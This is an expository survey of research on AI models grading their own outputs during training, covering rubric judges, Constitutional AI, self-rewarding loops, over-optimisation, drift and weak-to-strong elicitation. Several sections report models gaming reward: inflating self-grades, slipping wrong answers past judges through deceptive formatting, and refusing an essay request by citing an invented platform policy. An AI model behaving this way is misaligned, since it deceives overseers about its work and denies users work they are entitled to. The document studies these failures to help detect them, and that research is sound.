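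In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violations when it was shown the whole set. In another case that Liao and colleagues describe, a model tells someone who is "buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B flagged the reply when it checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but not when it checked all 57 rules.

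Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules showed a significant change, nearly always towards leniency. The overall verdict conflicted with the separate verdicts in about 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were all 57. When judges had to give a verdict on every rule first, their overall verdict almost always followed from those verdicts. The judges could combine verdicts correctly, so the inconsistency came from reading the individual rules differently.

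Some of the growth with the number of rules may be arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags an innocent reply 2% of the time on each rule, and these mistakes are independent, 57 separate checks will flag it at least once 68% of the time. Leniency is also sometimes correct. Lawyers interpret a clause in light of the whole statute, and "be concise" reasonably means something different beside a rule to be thorough. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare against, so they could not tell which reading was right. But the judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks highest, such as trying to prevent imminent harm. Adding a rule about tone should not weaken a rule meant to be absolute.

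Adding a criterion to a long standard can therefore change the verdicts on existing criteria, so those need testing again. An auditor who gives a judge the whole document may also apply a looser standard than the one used in training, because many training methods reward a model for following one rule at a time. Checking every rule separately avoids this but requires 57 requests instead of one. The effect may be smaller for specific medical criteria, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading them one at a time changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

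Telling judges to consider each rule in turn made some more consistent and others less so. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts worked better and reduced the inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Liao and colleagues also had a model rewrite the rules. The two best versions resolved the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and created a new conflict in 4%. Both versions stated which rules take priority and where exceptions apply, so the judge no longer had to decide this.

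### Qualities that nobody has written down

Supporters argue that rubrics make judgment open to inspection. Jayalath and colleagues point out that anyone can see which criteria a reply met or failed, whereas a bare 7 out of 10 doesn't show this. The patient with palpitations could read the doctor's six criteria and object that none of them requires a reply short enough to take in while frightened. Because the criteria were written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate that only 8.6% of the weight concerned faults. A judge without a rubric might have the same imbalance, but it would be much harder to find.

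One objection to rubrics is that a list of criteria can't capture some qualities, and sincerity in a condolence letter may be one. A criterion such as "mentions a specific memory of the father" is easy to check, but a model can satisfy it with a memory that feels perfunctory. "Sounds sincere" is closer to what the family wants, but it relies on the judge's own taste, which the rubric was meant to replace. Detailed criteria also don't guarantee impartial marking, as GPT-5's leniency towards its own failed programs showed.

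Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the judge read the rubric and make one overall judgment, which leaves room for qualities the rubric omits. But this also hides how the judge weighed the criteria, so a developer loses some of the transparency that made the rubric attractive.

Inspection helps with the premise about standards only if the people served do some of it. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and models wrote most of the rubrics used for training. Physicians are the right people to say which symptoms need an ambulance, but patients know better whether a reply calmed or frightened them. None of these experiments asked patients to read the criteria or choose between replies. Their reactions could supply criteria that experts missed. Even when patients couldn't explain why they disliked a reply, their choices would still show that the rubric had left something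 out.

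## What happens when a model is trained on its own grades

Patients can correct a rubric before training starts, but training then changes the replies the judge has to mark. The fourth premise of the argument for self-evaluation is that the judge is as good at marking the new replies as it was at marking the old ones.

The self-grading loop has four steps:

1. The policy writes several outputs for each request.
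2. A judge, which is the policy itself or a copy of it, grades them.
3. Training makes the outputs with better grades more likely.
4. The changed policy writes the next outputs, and the cycle repeats.

If developers freeze the judge, it applies the same standard throughout training, but it never improves, and the policy has all that time to learn its weak spots. If they instead update the judge along with the policy, the judge may get better or worse, and developers can't tell which from the grades alone. A model can also grade and revise a draft within one conversation, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls inference refinement. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a bad grade spoils only that draft, whereas a bad grade in training slightly alters every draft the model writes afterwards.

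Suppose a hospice trains its letter-writing model on the model's own grades. The grades might rise from 6 to 9 while the letters stay the same (inflated grades). The model might learn to put a certain phrase in every letter because that phrase raises the grade (exploited quirks). The letters might all come to follow one pattern, even if each is good on its own (loss of variety). Or the grading standard might gradually change, so that an 8 in June means something different from an 8 in January (drift of the standard).

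If the model grades every letter three points too high, the same drafts still win, so the error matters only when someone relies on the grade itself, for example to decide which letters to send. But if the model favors a particular phrase, drafts that use it move up the ranking, and the policy learns to use it too.

### Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known early version of the loop in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained a model to be harmless without any human labels of harm, using 16 principles they wrote to describe less harmful replies. A model already trained to be helpful answered about 183,000 requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply against a randomly chosen principle and revised it. A second model learned to imitate the revisions. It then wrote pairs of replies, and a language model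 chose the less harmful of each pair according to one of the principles. A reward model learned to predict those choices and supplied the score for reinforcement learning. People still made about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models judged the model trained on its own grades less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. It almost never evaded sensitive questions. Part of its advantage may come from a change in instructions. The researchers asked these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained a refusal, but the other models were trained on labels from an earlier period, when workers had tended to reward evasion.

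With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to provocative requests. When someone asked whether white people were superior to other races, it said no, explained why, and added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues got better and more varied replies by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, using all 16 principles, and training on the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts. A judge that reasoned before choosing became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which helped. They assessed these changes mainly by reading the outputs.

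The reward model in that experiment stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) updated the judge too. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 worked examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four replies to a request and gave each reply three grades out of 5. They then trained it to prefer its best-graded reply to its worst, and the updated model wrote and graded the replies in the next round.

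After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model's replies in 55.5% of comparisons and the old model's in 11.7%, with the rest tied. The second round brought a similar gain, with GPT-4 preferring the newer model's replies in 47.7% of comparisons and the previous model's in 12.5%. The model also got better at judging replies, and its agreement with human rankings of reply pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds.

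However, most of the judge's improvement came from the human rankings. Before it saw the grading examples, the model agreed with people on only 65.1% of pairs. The examples added 13.6 points, and self-grading added 3. Self-grading hardly changed how often people ranked first the replies that the judge gave a perfect 5, which matters for training. That share rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then slipped to 43.2%. Replies more than doubled in average length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the results. For the human check, the researchers themselves compared replies to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them.

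Later researchers tried to improve the judge directly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a version of self-rewarding in which the model also evaluates its own judgments. The paper notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and its own method has the model grade each step of a solution separately.

### How much of a rising grade is real

Suppose the judge's score for a letter is the letter's quality plus a quirk, such as a fondness for certain phrases, and the two are unrelated. If both follow a bell curve across the model's drafts, picking drafts by score produces a gain that is only partly real:

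real share of the gain = Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(quirk))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and quirk both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the share is 100 ÷ 200, or half. The best-scoring of eight letters will then score about 20 points above the average, but its quality will be about 10 points above the average.

Training on such letters makes the drafts more alike in quality, because the policy stops writing the bad ones. Suppose the standard deviation of quality falls to 5 points while that of the quirk stays at 10. The real share falls from half to 25 ÷ 125, or a fifth. The best-scoring of eight letters still scores about 16 points above the average, but its quality is only about 3 points above average. A developer watching the scores would think training had slowed a little, when it had nearly stopped improving the letters. The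 share would stay at half if the variation in the quirk shrank just as fast.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula and point out that it can't explain why quality fell in their experiments. Under the formula, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. They think quality fell mainly because training led the policy to write kinds of text on which the judge's rules of thumb no longer held. For example, a judge may have learned that longer letters are better because this was true of letters between 50 and 200 words. If the policy then writes a 600-word letter, the judge gives it a higher score even though the extra length makes it worse.

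A quirk also has to be stable for a policy to learn it. If a judge gives a letter a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next, the errors tend to cancel over many updates. Averaging repeated grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces them further.

Gao and colleagues also made the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy against each small model and scored it with the large one, treating that score as the policy's true quality. As training continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

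They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain in true score fitted these curves:

- choosing the best of *n* drafts: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. When choosing among drafts, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Choosing the best of eight drafts takes *d* to only about 1.1, and choosing the best of 60,000 takes it to only 3.2. A hospice that picks the best of eight letters therefore optimizes only weakly against the judge's grades.

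Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, stayed reliable for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

The curves describe only the mismatch between two models. If the large model's judgments also differ from what people want, real quality will fall sooner than the curves suggest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences instead of using a separate reward model. Yuan and colleagues used a method of this kind.

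### Grades that rise while the work does not

The easiest way for a model to get a high grade is to award itself one. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested whether two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, would learn to do this. Wireheading means tampering with the measure of success instead of succeeding. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised a news article in one sentence. They trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

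- Control: an outside score sets the reward.
- Honest: the model also grades itself, but the outside score still sets the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

Under the Selfgrade condition, a summary that deserves 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2 if the model grades it honestly and 1 if the model gives it full marks. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

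The figure for summaries probably overstates the harm. Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low, and a sensible grade for it could look inflated. In the Honest condition, where the model had nothing to gain, inflation was about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other two tasks. The incentive accounts for only the remaining 0.37 or so, which is much closer to its effect on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models have more incentive to tamper on ambiguous tasks because honest work brings less reward there.

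Removing the incentive reduced the inflation but not the overconfidence. Calibrating a judge and then freezing it may avoid both. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose developers matched its probabilities to the correctness of answers by four other models. Over 25,600 answers from a policy the judge had never seen, its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Those answers could be checked against a key, but the hospice's letters have none. The hospice could instead ask bereaved readers to grade a few letters from each stage of training, and check whether the gap between their grades and the model's is widening.

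### Quirks that the policy learns to exploit

A policy that has no control over its grades can still learn to fool the judge. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B solve arithmetic puzzles, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, while a frozen copy marked the solutions. A program tracked the true success rate but played no part in training. At first, the judge caught nearly all wrong solutions under each of four versions of its instructions. Under three of them, the policy then learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, using tricks such as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Under the most explicit version, success rose by about 20% over the starting level, as it did when the program gave the rewards instead of the judge.

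The judge's scores stayed high when the policy cheated, so they would not have led a developer to the right instructions. Simonds and colleagues refined the instructions to reduce the number of wrong solutions that the judge passed, which a program could count. With condolence letters, only readers could identify the bad ones that the judge passed.

Training on noisy grades can still improve a model. On simple calculus problems, the frozen copy misjudged about 10% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, yet the model being trained improved. In a harder test, the model trained on 9,000 practice problems of its own and graded its own answers. Its score on the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues attribute the plateau to the fact that the judge never improved. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is fewer than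 two problems. A model can also improve with a judge that is worse at the task. GPT-4o scored 42% on the same exam, but with GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger model rose from 50% to 67%.

Chance can also affect whether a policy learns to exploit a weakness in its judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge on school mathematics, in five training runs differing only in random seed. In three runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same. The judge passed 54% of wrong answers before training and 75–82% afterwards, and the answers grew longer. The other two runs showed no such change. A different reward, which kept the submitted answer from anchoring the judge's check, prevented the problem in all three runs that used it. The story-writing models that kept improving when trained on a frozen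 copy's comparisons also show that exploitation is avoidable, but a single run without exploitation is weak evidence that a method is safe.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before grading is harder to fool. The study used a setup like Gao and colleagues' on open-ended requests. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the "gold" scores. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to imitate those scores, some giving only a number and others reasoning first. Three small policies were then trained to score well with these judges.

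Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall. Detailed rubrics and a penalty for diverging from the original model did not prevent it. The usual test of a judge, which measures its agreement with the gold model on a fixed set of replies, did not predict the fall. The best non-reasoning judge scored 89.7 and a reasoning judge scored 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement.

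Policies trained against the reasoning judges also earned high gold scores, and the researchers discovered why only when they read the outputs. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, mark the end of its reply, praise the refusal as correct and quote an invented policy that forbade the task. When one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, the model claimed that platform policy did not allow it to write text. All of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern.

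The trick also fooled a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's replies to a standard model's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3, two leading models of 2025. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick, but the warning didn't work. Newer judges may notice the trick, and the policies built on Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark. Still, a developer can't assume that a second model judge is an independent check. Anyone who had asked for the essay would have seen at once that it was missing, so having people read a sample of the best-graded outputs is an easy safeguard, at least against tricks this crude.

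Developers can also show the judge only the work. Simonds and colleagues showed it only the text between markers for the final answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an action, began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Its developers stopped giving credit for self-praise in parts of the prediction that have only one right value. Stock phrases that the judge likes are harder to exclude when the work is a letter, because they are part of the letter itself.

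### When every answer becomes the same

A model can also grade itself by agreement, treating the answer it gives most often as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. The model attempted each mathematics problem 32 times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. This works as long as the most common answer is usually right.

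With two of three sets of training problems, the model did as well on new problems as one trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it did as well at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. It ended up writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. Just as accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model diverged sharply from the original model.

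Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, was enough to detect the collapse and show when to stop training. They also tried taking the majority answers once, from the original model, instead of updating them. Training then stayed stable and the results were about as good. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, identified by how often the model's answers to the same problem matched, prevented the collapse for three passes through the data.

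A reward for agreement would favour letters that the model could send to any family. Preferring familiar text has a similar effect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which a reply's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. At full strength, each round of training squares the odds between two replies. Suppose a model opens 60% of its letters with one phrase and 40% with another, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The odds become 2.25 to 1 after one round, about 5 to 1 after two and about 26 to 1 after three. Without anyone having judged the first phrase better, the model now uses it to open 96% of its letters. In *SERL* (2026), Ou, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on open-ended requests with an existing method that rewards confidence, and found no improvement on a benchmark of general questions. They attribute this to a conflict between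 such rewards and varied, creative replies.

Ordinary training after the first stage of learning from text also reduces variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety by how hard it was for a model to predict each new reply to a request after reading the previous ones. In OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish a version from every stage, variety fell after training on example replies, again after training on preferences, and further after training with verifiable rewards. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Models trained to follow instructions wrote a much narrower range of stories than the versions without that training, and the range was usually narrower in larger models. Asking them to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, did not make up the difference.

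*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models on 15 tasks and found that the same training method had different effects on the variety of a model's outputs, depending on the data used earlier in training. None of these measurements isolates self-grading, so they don't show whether it reduces variety more than training on human preferences does.

A judge that sees only one family's drafts can't detect this, but someone outside the training loop could compare letters to different families and count the shared openings without judging their quality. Using more principles may help prevent the problem. Bai and colleagues found that it made the model's revisions more varied, though they did not measure by how much.

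### A standard that moves

When a judge is updated, its interpretation of a criterion can change even though the wording stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift. If the hospice's rubric asks for warmth and effusive letters keep winning, the judge may start to equate warmth with effusiveness and mark down restrained letters it once accepted.

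Ou and colleagues trained a model's judging along with its writing, to try to keep its verdicts reliable as it changed. Qwen3-8B wrote four replies to each request and compared every pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. Each reply was rewarded according to how often it won. The model was also rewarded for verdicts that fitted the overall ranking and penalised for those that contradicted it. After a few dozen training steps, GPT-4o chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's 62.8% of the time, and its stories 61.5% of the time. On the benchmark of general questions, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

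Most of that last gain disappeared without the safeguards. The win rate reached only 54.5% when the judge had no reward of its own. It reached only 54.0% when the researchers stopped swapping the order of the replies, because the judge came to favour whichever it read second. The researchers also ignored comparisons between replies of very different lengths and gave more credit to shorter winners. Without this length control, summaries soon passed 1,000 tokens, rather than about 600.

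But the judge's reward measures only whether its verdicts are consistent with one another, so training would also reinforce a consistent preference for effusive letters. The training was also short. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed only after hundreds of steps, and the policies that learned to fool Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges took 700 to 1,000, though steps in different experiments are not equivalent.

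To detect drift, a developer can have each new version of the judge grade the same letters, which people have already ranked. Yuan and colleagues did this with their human rankings. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss the drift. If every round reverses a random 3% of the judge's verdicts on pairs of letters, the judge will agree with the original on only about 77% of pairs after ten rounds.

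The survey suggests anchoring the scores to a fixed, capable judge or to human annotations kept out of training. Freezing the judge prevents this kind of semantic drift, but the letters it grades still change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed judge that agrees less with people as it encounters new kinds of cases, and finds that repeatedly recalibrating the judge's instructions can restore its performance.

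Gao and colleagues estimate what a developer would gain by retraining the judge on fresh labels during training. If the policy covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with new labels at each stage, its final quality rises by β*d* log *k*. Going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four, which takes twice as many extra rounds of labelling. The estimate assumes that the fresh labels come from the people whose approval the developer wants, or from a good stand-in for them. Labels from the model's latest version would carry over any quirk it had picked up.

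## Grounding a model's judgement in checkable tasks and expert gradings

Few developers can afford fresh labels from people throughout training, so researchers have looked for cheaper standards that don't come from the model's own grading. One is accuracy on checkable tasks, which will make a model better at judging condolence letters only if both kinds of task draw on some of the same skills. Another is what the model learned from human writing before it was trained as an assistant, which helps only if that includes a concept of the quality people want. A third is a small set of expert gradings, which works only if the experts want what the letters' recipients want and a model can learn their standard from a few thousand examples.

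### A critic that keeps practising on checkable tasks

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used checkable tasks in this way to train Kimi K2, an open model it released in 2025. Programs score many of K2's attempts at mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judges its own replies:

1. As policy, K2 writes several replies to a request.
2. As critic, K2 compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
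3. The ranking provides the reward for training the policy.
4. The critic also trains on the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks, where the results are known.

K2 first learned to judge from public and in-house preference datasets. Moonshot added step 4 so that the critic would keep up with the policy and be corrected by outside signals. Kimi's announcement describes this as using verifiable rewards to better estimate non-verifiable ones.

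Suppose the policy starts ending its solutions with an assurance that it has checked every detail. If these solutions are wrong as often as others, the critic learns to give the assurance no credit, and may then ignore a similar one at the end of a research plan. But the critic can't learn from mathematics problems whether a particular family would welcome a mention of prayer.

Moonshot also relies on the rubrics to prevent reward hacking. Two of them forbid replies that open by praising the user or that explain why they are good. Others reward clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident replies where caution would be better, because they penalise hedging and reward a single clear answer. That preference comes from the rubrics, so accuracy in mathematics would not correct it.

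K2 won 85% of its comparisons on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, which a model judges. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall in a public arena based on blind human votes. Both results are for the finished model, so we can't tell from them whether step 4 helped. The Arena-Hard result is also weak evidence of good writing, since a policy that had learned to refuse requests won about 90% of its comparisons there.

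### Does the accuracy carry over?

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to reason before choosing the better of two replies. The training data were 5,000 pairs of right and wrong mathematics answers and 17,000 pairs of replies to real chatbot requests. The worse reply in each chatbot pair came from a model that had answered a distorted version of the request. A judge could often spot it by checking which reply answered the original request, so even these pairs required little subjective judgement. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of replies to problems with checkable answers and on pairs that chatbot users had voted on.

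| Judge | Accuracy on checkable pairs | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, before training | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B, trained as a judge | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 70B, trained on another model's reasoning | 71.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 8B, before training | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama 8B, trained as a judge | 59.2% | 60.3% |

The large model gained 7.2 points on checkable pairs but only 0.4 on human preferences. The small model gained about 4 points on both, perhaps because it was still learning to compare two texts carefully, which the large one could already do. Some of the shortfall on preferences must come from disagreement among users, since even an excellent judge would contradict many of their votes. But a model can score higher than 66.3% on the preferences. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, reached 68.0% on them and 76.5% on the checkable pairs.

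Chatbot users often vote for the correct reply, so a test of taste alone could show even less carry-over. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes such a test, with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers discarded texts with factual errors, disruptive grammar or obvious failures to follow the prompt, as well as pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). The researchers kept only pairs in which at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

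Fourteen general-purpose models picked the favoured text 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%. One of them, built to judge mathematics, scored 53.5% on the Chinese pairs. Only RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before judging, did much better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reasoning judges in general, but two similar judges built on other models scored between 50% and 63%, and general-purpose models with extended reasoning had no advantage either.

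Much of a judge's apparent skill on ordinary preference data may therefore be skill at spotting errors. But the near-chance scores don't prove that the judges had no taste. The annotators' scale put originality above competence, so a judge that shared general readers' preferences might disagree with it about half the time.

Neither experiment reproduced K2's loop, in which the critic keeps training on the policy's newest attempts. A simpler remedy is to train the policy itself on some checkable tasks alongside the judged ones, but *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a mix of 70% judged and 30% program-checked prompts failed. That model had learned from a separate judge to wrap short answers in full sentences, which lowered its scores on tests that expected the bare answer. Its developers had trained the judge on labels from other models and not compared it with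 the preferences of speakers of the languages concerned.

The judge also never saw the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers added a reward for brevity in that reasoning, the reasoning's average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. They then changed the reward to penalise only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit. Adding a checkable measure can therefore give the model a new target to exploit, even when the measure is accurate.

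### What has to hold before anyone can trust the transfer

Bowkis and colleagues set out what such transfer requires, calling the easier task a training proxy and the intended one the true task. Performance on the proxy must reliably indicate performance on the true task. Both this link and the model's performance on the proxy must still hold when the model moves from training to real use.

For K2's critic, this means that getting better at judging proofs must come with getting better at judging letters, even as the letters change. Training the critic on fresh outputs helps it cope with that change. Bowkis and colleagues consider this continued training promising, and worry more about whether performance on the proxy correlates with performance on the true task in the first place.

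For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be able to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Skill at the first task may not carry over to the second, even though the two look closely related. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn to predict flawed results very well, and nobody can discover this without a way to evaluate the new experiments. The developer would need either a theory good enough to predict what carries over or a better way to evaluate the experiments the model designs.

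Letters are an easier case because people can judge them. A hospice could measure its critic's accuracy on proofs and its agreement with bereaved readers about letters at several points in training. If accuracy on proofs rose from 80% to 90% while agreement with readers stayed at 60%, the hospice would know that practice on proofs was not helping with letters.

Bowkis and colleagues think models write well because developers also train them on writing tasks, using human feedback or the models' own critiques. They consider this a simpler explanation than the idea that skill in mathematics and code spreads to everything else.

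### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model trained on much of what people have published, including many condolence letters and complaints about bad ones, may already be able to judge fairly well what makes a letter kind. Further training might only need to draw out that ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model could teach a stronger one. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. The small model represented people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

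The large model learned to copy its teacher's mistakes to some extent. But suppose a small model teaches a large one to label letters as kind or unkind, and the small model is often fooled by sarcasm. If the large model already understands kindness, labelling letters by whether they are kind will match most of its teacher's labels, and this may be easier to learn than the exact pattern of its teacher's errors.

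On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's accuracy and the best GPT-4 could attain. An extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident predictions when they differed from the labels raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict human preferences between ChatGPT replies, however, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the weaker model were right 60% of the time and the best attainable accuracy were 70%, recovering 10% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 61%.

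Burns and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to predict text may have no ready-made concept of preferences between replies. Further training on the same conversations, without the ratings, raised the recovered share by roughly 10 to 20 points, which fits that explanation.

These experiments used models from the early GPT-4 period, and Burns and colleagues list reasons why the results may be too optimistic. Future models may be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. The tasks may also have appeared in some form in GPT-4's training text, whereas examples of abilities beyond any person's would not. The confidence term has a further drawback on subjective tasks, because it treats a disagreement with the teacher as the teacher's mistake, even when the teacher is a family that dislikes flowery letters and is therefore right to mark them down.

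### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), did without the teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a whole set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the rest. To score a set of labels, the researchers hide one label at a time, show the model all the others and record the probability it gives to the hidden one:

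score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the hidden labels) − (number of contradictions)

Here α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. If the model gives each of three hidden labels a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.32. If it can only guess and gives each 0.5, they add up to −2.08. Labels that follow one clear idea therefore score higher than haphazard ones.

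Giving every example the same label is the easiest way to make labels predictable, so the researchers also penalise contradictions. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, which rules out marking every claim true. Without this rule, the method nearly always collapsed on preference data.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

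1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the labelled ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent alternatives and change whichever label improves the score most.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

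The search can revisit earlier examples, so the random starting labels do little lasting harm. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

On Alpaca, a collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority verdict of four people more often than one trained on human labels. Only one person had labelled each comparison in the human training data, so those labels were noisy. Labels with the same overall accuracy but random errors worked less well. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from labels that fit its own understanding. If so, it may also learn the mistakes in those labels more easily.

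The method then labelled part of the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reward model trained on these labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant trained with the first reward model beat an assistant trained with the second in 60% of comparisons, although the judge was another reward model. *Beyond Correctness* reports that RewardBench mostly covers safety, factual errors and following instructions, and that reward models can do well on it and still perform close to chance on matters of style.

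To see where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. In every pair of poems, the one containing the word "sun" counted as better, but the model was told only to choose the better poem. It did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Stating the preference in a sentence would presumably have fixed this, but then a person would have supplied the standard.

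Coherence also cannot settle a difference in taste. One edit of the library essay opens with the author's memory and the other with borrowing figures. Labels would be easy to predict from one another if they always favoured the personal opening, or if they always favoured the figures. The search would probably end up with whichever taste came more naturally to the model. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. Long texts are also a problem, because the model must read many labelled examples at once.

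### Nine automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Jiaxin Wen and others at Anthropic later had AI agents search for better elicitation methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with 0.5 billion. Each copy could run its own experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions to a server that returned how much of the performance gap they had recovered. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

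Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They did much better when each had a different, vaguely described starting point. Without one, they converged on a few similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the human researchers.

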